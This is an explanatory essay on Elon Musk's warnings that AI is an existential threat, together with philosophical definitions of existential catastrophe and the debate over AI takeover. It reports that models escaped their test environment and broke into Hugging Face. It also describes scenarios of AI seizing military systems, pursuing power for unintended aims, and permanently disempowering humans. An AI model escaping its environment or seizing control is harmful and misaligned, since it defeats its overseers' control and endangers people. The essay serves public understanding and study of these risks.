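# Elon Musk's claim that AI is an existential risk: what it means, whether an action taken now could be irreversible, and over what period the risk is judged

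## What Elon Musk has said about AI and human survival

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned since 2014 that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation. Some versions of his claim are much stronger than others. He has called AI the biggest threat to human existence, ranked it above nuclear weapons, and put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. In 2026 he added that humans will probably not be in control in ten years' time. Over the same period he helped found OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then set up a competitor.

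The warnings are mostly about AI more capable than people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, or than all humans together, at nearly every intellectual task. Musk uses the terms more loosely. When lawyers asked him in court to describe AGI, he said it was AI "as smart as any human", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Capability becomes dangerous when a system is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims other than those its makers or users intended. People can switch off a misaligned spam filter, but a misaligned superintelligence could anticipate the attempt, so they might not succeed.

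The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of "existential risk" in 2002, and for years mainly academics used the phrase. Musk popularised it, though he tends to say "existential threat" and rarely defines the term.

### Warnings, 2014 to 2018

Musk's best-known line dates from October 2014, when he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). He then described the man in such stories who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out. The image is about overconfident builders. Musk said AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and asked for an international framework to regulate it. Kedmey reports no mechanism, date or odds for this threat.

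In January 2015 Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and more than 150 others signed an open letter drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit on whose scientific advisory board Musk sat. The signatories expected great benefits from AI, perhaps an end to disease and poverty, and asked for research on keeping AI systems safe and under human control. The letter was much milder than Musk's own comparison of AI to a demon. The physicist Max Tegmark circulated it partly to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and researchers who thought the press had exaggerated the danger, so Musk's signature is weak evidence of how worried he was.

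Musk made his fullest early argument in July 2017, when he spoke to the National Governors Association, which represents the governors of the US states. According to *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017), he argued that governments usually regulate after people have been hurt, as they did with cars, aircraft and drugs. That works because the harm falls on some individuals while society survives and learns. Musk thought AI could harm civilisation as a whole, so that by the time regulators reacted it would be "too late". He also argued that companies would not hold back by themselves, because if one lab paused, its shareholders would ask why it was not moving as fast as its competitors. In his view, only a regulator could make every team stop at once.

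Musk also gave the governors a scenario in which an AI told to raise the value of defence investments might use hacking and disinformation to start a war. This would be misalignment in the strict sense, because the AI would start a war nobody asked for as an effective way to reach the goal it was given. The same summer he wrote on Twitter that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea", and in September he named competition between countries for AI superiority as the most likely cause of a third world war.

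Musk has repeatedly compared AI to nuclear weapons. He had already done so on Twitter by the time of the 2014 speech, and in 2018 he argued that AI posed the greater threat, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*. In a 2023 post, reproduced in IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI*, he narrowed the claim to AGI, which he rated "significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons". He reasoned that very smart people have trouble imagining something much smarter than themselves. The comparison ranks one danger above the other without estimating how likely either is.

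### From a pause to a company

In March 2023 Musk signed a second open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, according to *Elon Musk, interviu* on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro.

Four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, reported the launch alongside his earlier warnings. The company had recruited from Google's DeepMind and from Microsoft, and had taken on as an adviser Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI. Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind and an original board member of OpenAI, which he left in 2018. In May 2023 he had called himself "a huge idiot" when discussing his departure from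 OpenAI before its success.

The estimate now associated with Musk dates from October 2024, when he told an investment summit in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was a chance it "goes bad", which "could be 10% to 20%". He did not say what going bad would involve. His company xAI was then reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). According to IBTimes UK, Musk gave the same range in March 2025.

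### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He had given at least $38 million to what began as a nonprofit, and he alleged that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its mission by turning it into a profit-making business. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and on 28 April Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, describes him contrasting two futures from popular fiction, the killer machines of *The Terminator* and the benign technology of *Star Trek*. Musk traced his fears to a 2015 conversation with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who by Musk's account predicted utopia and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

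Before the jury came in, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She warned Musk's side in particular to keep to the question of whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. Jurors still heard some of the wider argument about AI. Musk told them of his "extreme concerns" about the technology. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour, testified that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

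On 18 May the jury found that Musk had missed the deadline to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims. Bennett and Holmes, for the US broadcaster PBS, report that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal. Much of the case had depended on when he learned of OpenAI's plans for a for-profit arm, and he testified that he had read only the first page of some documents sent to him.

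Jurors were instructed to skip the remaining questions once they found that the claims had been filed too late, as Mondaq's legal analysis *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. They never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so neither side can cite the verdict as a ruling on OpenAI's conduct or on the danger of AI. According to the same analysis, written some months after the verdict, Musk had not yet filed a notice of appeal, his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and the judge had sent the parties to mediation.

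### "Let's enjoy the ride"

In July 2026 Musk gave a long interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. A transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), preserves his wording, which was less firm than some press summaries. Asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, he answered "I think it is unlikely". That answer is ambiguous by itself, but he then said that if AI is to people as people are to chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge, which shows he meant that humans were unlikely to be in control.

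Musk neither confirmed nor withdrew the 10 to 20 percent figure in his exchange with Minton Beddoes, although IBTimes UK reported that he repeated it. She quoted the range and asked whether he had changed his view, and he replied that the risk is "not zero". When she asked again whether the chance was still that high, he talked about the heat death of the universe.

She then asked if he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he said. The reply is odd, since anybody can decline to board a rocket, but it shows that he now thinks nobody can avoid the risk from AI. The comparison leaves out his own part in that risk, since he is also developing AI.

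Musk gave two reasons for not trying to stop AI. The first is that he would fail, because progress is "inexorable". The second is that the most likely outcome is "incredible abundance for all", so even with a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it". The second reason is a bet that the good outcome is worth the risk, and it would apply even if a pause were easy. He concluded, "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point."

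In August Musk drew a more combative conclusion from the same premise. After SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, he told the staff that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control one day, and so his company had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, drew on a report in The Information and asked why it should matter who builds first if control is lost either way. One possible answer is that the first builder might shape what the AI cares about, which could matter a great deal after control is lost. But Landymore found no such argument in the reported remarks, only the claim that Musk's company should come out ahead.

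Then in September the industry's mood shifted. OpenAI had disclosed that models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Musk responded, "Dario is right" (AFP, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

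For two months Musk had seemed to have given up on slowing AI, so this looked like a reversal. He explained himself on 15 September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. According to *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, by the Chinese journalist 李, Musk agreed with Amodei about how serious the danger was but did not mean to endorse a particular regulatory plan. He thought the risk might grow exponentially as models improved, and that any sufficiently clever model seemed to try to escape its restrictions. He wanted rival labs to begin testing each other's models before release immediately. Asked if everyone would be dead in ten years, he joked that everyone dies someday, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*. Pressed for an example of the threat, he described an AI that takes over military systems and orders a nuclear launch.

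### The charge of self-interest

Critics have repeatedly accused Musk of using the danger of AI for his own ends. OpenAI's lead counsel told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle, and Altman says Musk sued to weaken a competitor. The pause letter raises the same suspicion, since a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back the market leader while Musk prepared to enter the market. Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked to the lawyers that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in the same field.

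*Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, The Economist's article on the July interview, describes his decision to look on the bright side, too, as "a choice that conveniently serves his own interests". SpaceX's AI arm is building systems to do office work and Tesla is building humanoid robots to do physical work, so the abundance he predicts would come from products like the ones he sells. IBTimes Australia reports that SpaceX was aiming for $100 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, and that its AI business was a large part of that effort.

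At the All-In Summit, Musk mocked people at OpenAI and Anthropic for saying that their models have a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they would like, as 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Musk. He gave his own estimate of 10 to 20 percent while xAI was seeking investors, and SpaceX had sold shares to the public earlier in 2026.

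Musk has answered the charge in several ways. He said in court that he could have set up OpenAI as a for-profit company, like his others, but chose not to "for the public good". He wanted a counterweight to Google, which he said had the money, the computers and the talent. He told The Economist that he had stayed out of AI for a long time, that his efforts to balance Google had only sped things up, and that one could either be sad about it or "join the club". In September 2026 he pointed out that his warnings predated the current debate.

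The last answer is the strongest, but only for Musk's earliest statements. In 2014 he had no AI lab to favour, and he was asking for oversight that would bind everyone. By 2017, the year he spoke to the governors, he and his co-founders were discussing a for-profit arm for OpenAI, and he wanted to be its chief executive with majority control. Brockman testified that Musk "said people needed to know he was in charge". The public-good defence fits OpenAI's founding better than it fits what Musk wanted two years later.

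If warnings serve Musk when he is behind and reassurance serves him when he is selling, self-interest can explain anything he says, so it doesn't help a listener judge which statements are true. His self-interest is a good reason not to treat his confidence as evidence, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Other people with different incentives have reached similar conclusions about the danger.

### What has changed

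In October 2026 Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that there was some chance of AI becoming a threat to human existence and that he could do nothing to stop it (Колиниченко, 2026, *Маск*). He also thought that AI would control itself and that not even the rich would control it, according to TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* quotes his joke about the prospect of humans no longer being in charge: "I hope AI is nice to us."

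Musk still believes AI might end humanity, but he has mostly stopped believing that somebody could prevent this by halting AI development. In 2014 and 2017 he wanted governments to step in, and in 2023 he wanted a pause. By 2026 he was asking for rival labs to check each other's work while development continued. He told the Oakland jury that part of his older strategy had always been a kind of insurance. By Roytburg's account, he presented Neuralink, his brain-chip company, as a way to make AI safer by joining people to it, and compared SpaceX to a life insurance policy for the living world.

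The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the change goes deeper. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, published in February 2026, he concluded that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs that follow are conscious and intelligent. This is one critic's reading of one interview, and Mowshowitz also regards Musk as an unreliable narrator. Musk's later talk of abundance "for all" suggests that he expects people to be around to enjoy it.

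Musk's view has changed more clearly on control. In his 2014 image of a man with a pentagram summoning a demon, losing control was the whole disaster. In 2026 he expects people to lose control of AI, but thinks the likely result is prosperity. Whether a comfortable future in which people have no say would count as an existential catastrophe depends on what the phrase means.

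## What "existential risk" means

Philosophers who study existential risk use the phrase more narrowly than most people do. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and existential risk as the chance of such an event. A disaster could therefore kill billions of people without being existential, and an event that killed no one could be existential if it destroyed most of that potential for good.

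### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). A risk is endurable if people can recover from the harm or find ways to cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them permanently. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

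| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Some terrible events do not count as existential risks. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, although it could be terminal for the peoples it persecuted. He also excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

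Whether something is a risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could be sure of that yet, so Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk. By the same reasoning, Musk could be right to call AI an existential risk even if AI turns out to be harmless. But the term isn't very informative if it covers any chance above zero, and most of the disagreement about AI is over how large the chance is.

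*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) enlarged the grid of scope and severity. Scope now extended to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations, and severity ranged from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are those that are both pan-generational and crushing. The paper also changed the wording of the definition to the "premature extinction" of Earth-originating intelligent life or, for cases with survivors, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

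The definition includes "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever it does. Bostrom calls it an existential success if people last until the heat death of the universe and make reasonably good use of the time. So Musk was not addressing existential risk when he answered a question about the odds of human extinction by talking about the heat death of the universe.

Bostrom also chose the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" deliberately. He thinks it need not be a loss if people changed themselves so much that biologists would class them as a new species, and that permanently ruling out such a change might itself be a catastrophe. The phrase could also include artificial successors.

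### Four classes, three endpoints

Bostrom's 2013 paper divides existential risks into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

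In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse after a nuclear war and never recover, or a stable world government might block further technological change. Bostrom expects that survivors would normally rebuild, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not. He is even more doubtful about an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation each time without ever killing everyone.

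Flawed realization means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Machines might replace people and build a rich, capable civilisation but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy the wealth. Or things might start well and then decay, perhaps because humanity splits into competing factions that can never reunite.

Subsequent ruination covers futures that are promising until something, such as an attack by hostile extraterrestrials, destroys them. Bostrom included it for completeness, because people today can do little about it except reach technological maturity in good shape.

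The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and many writers now use his definition. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". The future could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation is intact but has little or no value. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Most of humanity's potential must be gone, but a remote chance of recovery may remain.

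Such a catastrophe may not look like one at the time. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the long-term outcome may already be catastrophic. By the same reasoning, Ord would count an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state.

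*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints for AI in particular: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The first two match Ord's. In the third, humans survive but permanently lose any real say over the course of civilisation. Unlike dystopia, disempowerment is defined by who makes decisions rather than by how bad life is, and according to the paper it could coincide with material prosperity.

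Evidence that AI could cause one kind of catastrophe is not evidence that it could cause another. A process that wrecked the world economy might not destroy civilisation. Even if civilisation collapsed, scattered populations that depend little on modern infrastructure might survive, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain what would kill them too.

### Why permanence matters more than the death toll

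The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for treating these outcomes as a separate category. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the bigger difference is between peace and the 99 percent war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

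The first war would kill nearly all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, and the second would kill only about 80 million more. But the survivors of the first war could have descendants, and Parfit pointed out that the Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Bostrom estimated that 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion, would be lost if humanity died out, assuming that a billion people could live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, with lives of about a century each.

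The argument assumes that the surviving 1 percent recover. If they never rebuilt, the 99 percent war would also be an existential catastrophe, of the kind Bostrom calls unrecovered collapse. Two wars with the same death toll could therefore be classified differently, depending on what happened in the following centuries. The world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust, among the worst events of the past, give little guidance on what counts as existential. They barely show on a graph of world population over the last century, and humanity's long-term prospects survived all of them.

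Worldwide but recoverable disasters are called global catastrophic risks. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used the term loosely for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Convergence Analysis complains that people often treat "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" as interchangeable, and also confuse the risk with the catastrophe. It cites a paper that gives the chance of a pandemic "causing an existential risk", which leaves unclear whether the figure is for extinction or only for some danger of it.

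### Judging before or after the fact

If permanence is the test, it seems hard to apply in time. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines this problem in detail and supposes that an existential catastrophe is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether an event meets that definition depends on how things actually turn out. If a dictator used AI to take over the world and the regime looked permanent, nobody could be certain that the takeover was an existential catastrophe while there was any chance of the regime falling.

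An after-the-fact definition can also count harmless-looking events as existential catastrophes. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of the people born as a result might found a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds applying the label to such an act a little strange, though not absurd.

A before-the-fact definition uses expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by how probable each one is. An event counts if it sharply lowers that average. In symbols, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

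E(V) − E(V, C) > α × [E(V) − E(V, X)]

where E(V) is the expected value of the future beforehand, E(V, C) is what it becomes if C happens, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The bracket is therefore everything that humanity's future is worth, and α is the fraction that must be lost. Greaves suggests that 90 percent would be a sensible value for α and that 50 percent would also be reasonable.

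Her test case is a worldwide dictatorship that is very likely to last until humanity dies out but has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. As an illustration, suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 0, the same as extinction. The day before the takeover, people have good reason to expect a free future with 60 percent probability and a worthless one otherwise, so the expected value is 60. The takeover cuts the chance of freedom to 1 percent and the expected value to 1. Because the future loses about 98 percent of its expected value, the takeover is an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition, and people can say so on the day it happens. Under the after-the-fact definition, there is only a 99 percent chance that it was an existential catastrophe, and people may not find out for thousands of years.

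Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already used a similar regime to criticise Bostrom's wording. The takeover seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people should try to avoid it for the same reasons as any other. But if humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. They concluded that "potential isn't binary" and proposed the expected-value definition instead. If the last hope of escape later disappears, the expected value in the example falls from 1 to 0, and they count that as a second existential catastrophe. An escape would be a "eucatastrophe", Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

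Greaves refined the definition in two ways. First, she considers what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. Suppose only the dictator's inner circle knows that the regime can never fall, and the public finds out years later. The public's hopes collapse when the news breaks, so a careless calculation would count the news as the catastrophe. Under her refinement, the catastrophe is the takeover. Second, she would require the loss to be permanent. Otherwise the definition would include a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people to torture, and everything returns to normal once they and the sadist have died.

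The before-the-fact approach is more useful to anyone who has to act, but its results depend on the evidence available to whoever is judging, so two well-informed people with different evidence could disagree about the same takeover. The Sienickis judge by outcomes, and insist that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that a collapse is irreversible. Both positions are coherent, provided that a speaker makes clear whether "existential catastrophe" refers to what happened or to what people had reason to expect.

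### Objections to the definitions

All of these definitions depend on judgments about what makes a future good, as Bostrom concedes. He describes extinction and stagnation in purely factual terms, but flawed realization and subsequent ruination only make sense with some standard of value. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, calls Bostrom's definitions "techno-utopian" and says that the expected-value versions are very similar. It also objects to the wider approach for treating the failure to realise a vast potential as a catastrophe that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent.

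The criticism is strongest against Bostrom's second class, permanent stagnation. A peaceful, contented society that stopped inventing things and lasted until the sun made the Earth uninhabitable would belong to this class because it never reached technological maturity, yet many people would call that a good outcome for humanity. The criticism is much weaker against Bostrom's example of a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem, which hardly anyone would defend.

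"Potential" is also vague, and Greaves considers several readings. If it means the best future that is still possible, then the dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of overthrow has destroyed no potential, since a free future remains possible. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition leaves out the disasters people worry about because they expect humanity to act badly. Greaves thinks the only satisfactory reading is expected value, in which case it would be clearer to drop the word "potential".

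Extinction is not equally bad on every ethical view. If the value of a world is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss. The implications of "person-affecting" views are less clear, because these views tie the badness of an outcome to its effects on particular people, and people who never exist cannot be harmed. Views that give great weight to suffering, or to the harm humans do to other species, may not treat extinction as bad at all. This is a problem for Greaves's formula, which uses extinction as its benchmark, and she accepts that anyone who doubts that extinction is bad would need a different one. Such a person could still think a permanent tyranny would be terrible.

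The last objection is to drawing any line between existential catastrophes and other outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, accepts that human extinction and existential catastrophe can each happen without the other, but argues that futures do not fall neatly into excellent ones and worthless ones. A permanent world dictator might want to do good, harm or something in between, and the value of the future would vary accordingly. Bostrom has said that the concept becomes less useful if outcomes are spread evenly over a wide range. The objection does not affect the clear cases, but it makes the middle ones, including Musk's latest forecast, much harder to classify.

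### Sorting Musk's phrases

Musk's simplest version of the claim is that AI could "kill us all". He said this to the jury in 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023) reports him saying it to reporters, when he put the chance at "above zero" but "low". Literal extinction qualifies under all the definitions, so long as nothing of comparable value takes humanity's place. The example he gave in September 2026, of an AI that takes over military systems and orders a nuclear launch, is a weaker case. Bostrom counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk partly because nobody could be sure that humanity would survive it, which is a much weaker claim than that it would probably kill everyone.

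Under Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions, which allow for successors to humanity, it need not be a catastrophe if intelligent, conscious machines replace *Homo sapiens* and flourish. Musk's loyalty to humans in particular, for which Larry Page called him a "specieist" in an old quarrel, goes beyond these definitions.

In 2017 Musk told the governors that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". The transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, shows him contrasting it with ordinary accidents, which harm only "certain sets of people within society". On Bostrom's 2002 grid, this contrast makes the risk global rather than local, but it does not show that the risk is terminal rather than endurable, because people recover from pandemics and world depressions, which also harm society as a whole. His warning that regulators would react "too late" comes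 closer to a claim of permanent harm, but he did not explain why society would be unable to rebuild. Taken by itself, the phrase "existential risk" as he used it describes a global catastrophic risk. The outcome he later gave odds for, "goes bad", is too vague to classify.

Musk's expectation that people will lose control is the difficult case because he paired it with a future of abundance in which "anyone can have anything they can think of". According to The Economist, he expects money to become meaningless within ten years.

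Whether this would count depends partly on whether people could take control back. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people, through their institutions, can still shape the important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, even if they do not supervise every decision. A society that delegates nearly everything but could reverse the delegation has not been permanently disempowered. Musk's comparison with chimpanzees suggests that he means irreversible disempowerment, since chimpanzees have no way to put themselves in charge.

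If humans lose control permanently, whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on how good the future would be. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a misaligned superintelligence that conserves humans the way humans conserve giant pandas as an existential catastrophe, but it stipulates that this future has almost no value. Musk, by contrast, forecasts abundance. In the earlier example, the future was worth 60 before the takeover. If permanent abundance under AI were worth 80, losing control would raise the expected value and would not be a catastrophe. If it were worth 20, two thirds of the value would be lost, which counts as an existential catastrophe at Greaves's 50 percent threshold but not at 90. People who think self-government is a large part of a good future will choose the lower number, and people who care mainly about comfort and happiness will choose the higher. The Sienickis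 also acknowledge that calling disempowerment existential involves judgments of this kind.

Abundance in 2036 would be weak evidence for the higher number. Bostrom argues that the value produced soon after technological maturity matters little compared with what the arrangement leads to over the following ages. He imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes, and points out that people might choose one that looks wonderful but is dismally flawed. If people are still in charge, they can notice and correct such a mistake. After a permanent handover they must rely on the AI continuing to treat them well, so even someone who would gladly give up self-government for abundance has reason to regard the handover as an existential risk, unless they can be confident of how the AI will behave long afterwards.

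## How AI could cause a permanent loss, and the case against

Someone can accept every definition of existential catastrophe and still doubt that AI could cause one. The usual argument that it could has five premises:

1. AI systems become far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Some of these systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
3. Power helps with almost any aim, so these systems try to gain it.
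4. People fail to notice this, or to correct it, while they still can.
5. Humanity dies out, or survives but permanently loses any real say over its future.

Each premise has to hold given the ones before it, so the conclusion is never more probable than the least probable of them. None of them requires a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a poorly specified objective can be enough, so whether AI will hate humanity is a poor guide to the danger.

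The premises describe misalignment, only one of the ways AI could do great harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also includes misuse, where a system follows the instructions of someone who intends harm, and systemic risk, where harm builds up as society comes to depend on AI even though no single system goes wrong. Musk's warnings about losing control are mostly about misalignment.

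Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the most pessimistic version of the argument. In their 2025 book, they argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Soares told the online magazine Persuasion that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that literally everybody dies.

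The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity and the Industrial Revolution did, and they think people can control it by fairly ordinary means.

### How far beyond human ability?

Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that he guessed AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Recent mathematical results are firmer evidence of AI's progress. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Earlier that autumn, OpenAI had published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of computing per problem, as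 Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #189*.

So AI already outdoes the best people in part of one discipline. That discipline suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Whether AI's lead will spread to other fields depends partly on whether AI can take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement, which is called recursive self-improvement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could do this and that people might lose control of the result, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

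Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful. An August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, the index to their newsletter, offers early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases cannot show how long that will remain true.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thinks the industry is wrong to build on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. They "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they can manipulate language, he told an audience in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The Riemann proof came seven months later, and a system that merely sounded clever could not have contributed much to it. But a proof consists entirely of symbols, so it does not show how well such models understand the physical world, which is the weakness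 LeCun's preferred designs address. He is nonetheless optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through other designs, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that anyone can place species, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. In their view, people have always extended their abilities with tools and AI is another tool, so there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

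To support this, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that both tasks belong to fields where events are so unpredictable that trained people already perform close to the best possible level. A rough tie between AI systems and teams of expert forecasters would fit the prediction, but a large and lasting AI lead would count heavily against it.

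The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* about a rapid rise to superintelligence, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The blogger Scott Alexander and his co-writers agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason why the limit should fall exactly at human ability. They note that someone in 1980 might have thought no one could forecast better than professional pundits, but researchers later found "superforecasters" who did, and then teams that beat the superforecasters. They answer the objection that intelligence has no single scale by saying that size has none either. A long thin snake may be larger or smaller than a man, depending on the measure, but a jumbo jet is larger than both.

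In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that biology has never fixed human ability, and that better tools, including AI, raise the performance of the human team too. That is true, but it makes the prediction harder to prove wrong. If the forecasters may consult the system they are competing with, they can hardly do much worse than it, and a tie no longer shows that the people are contributing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this has already happened in chess, where a human playing alongside a computer can do little better than defer to it. They expect few real-world tasks to go the same way, while the AI Futures Project expects most of them to. The evidence from mathematics now favours the AI Futures Project's view.

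### Where unintended aims would come from

Soares says that AI is "grown" rather than built. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but developers train a language model by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until its outputs score well. They can see which outputs scored well, but it is much harder to see what the system has learned to pursue.

Soares explained why he thinks this matters in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking. Humans evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led their ancestors to eat healthily because of what was available. Then people invented fast food and biscuits, and the same taste led them to eat unhealthily. The small difference between what people pursued and what evolution rewarded became large once technology gave them new options. Soares, who says "you don't get what you train for," expects the same of AI, so he thinks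 a model's helpfulness today probably won't carry over to a much more powerful successor.

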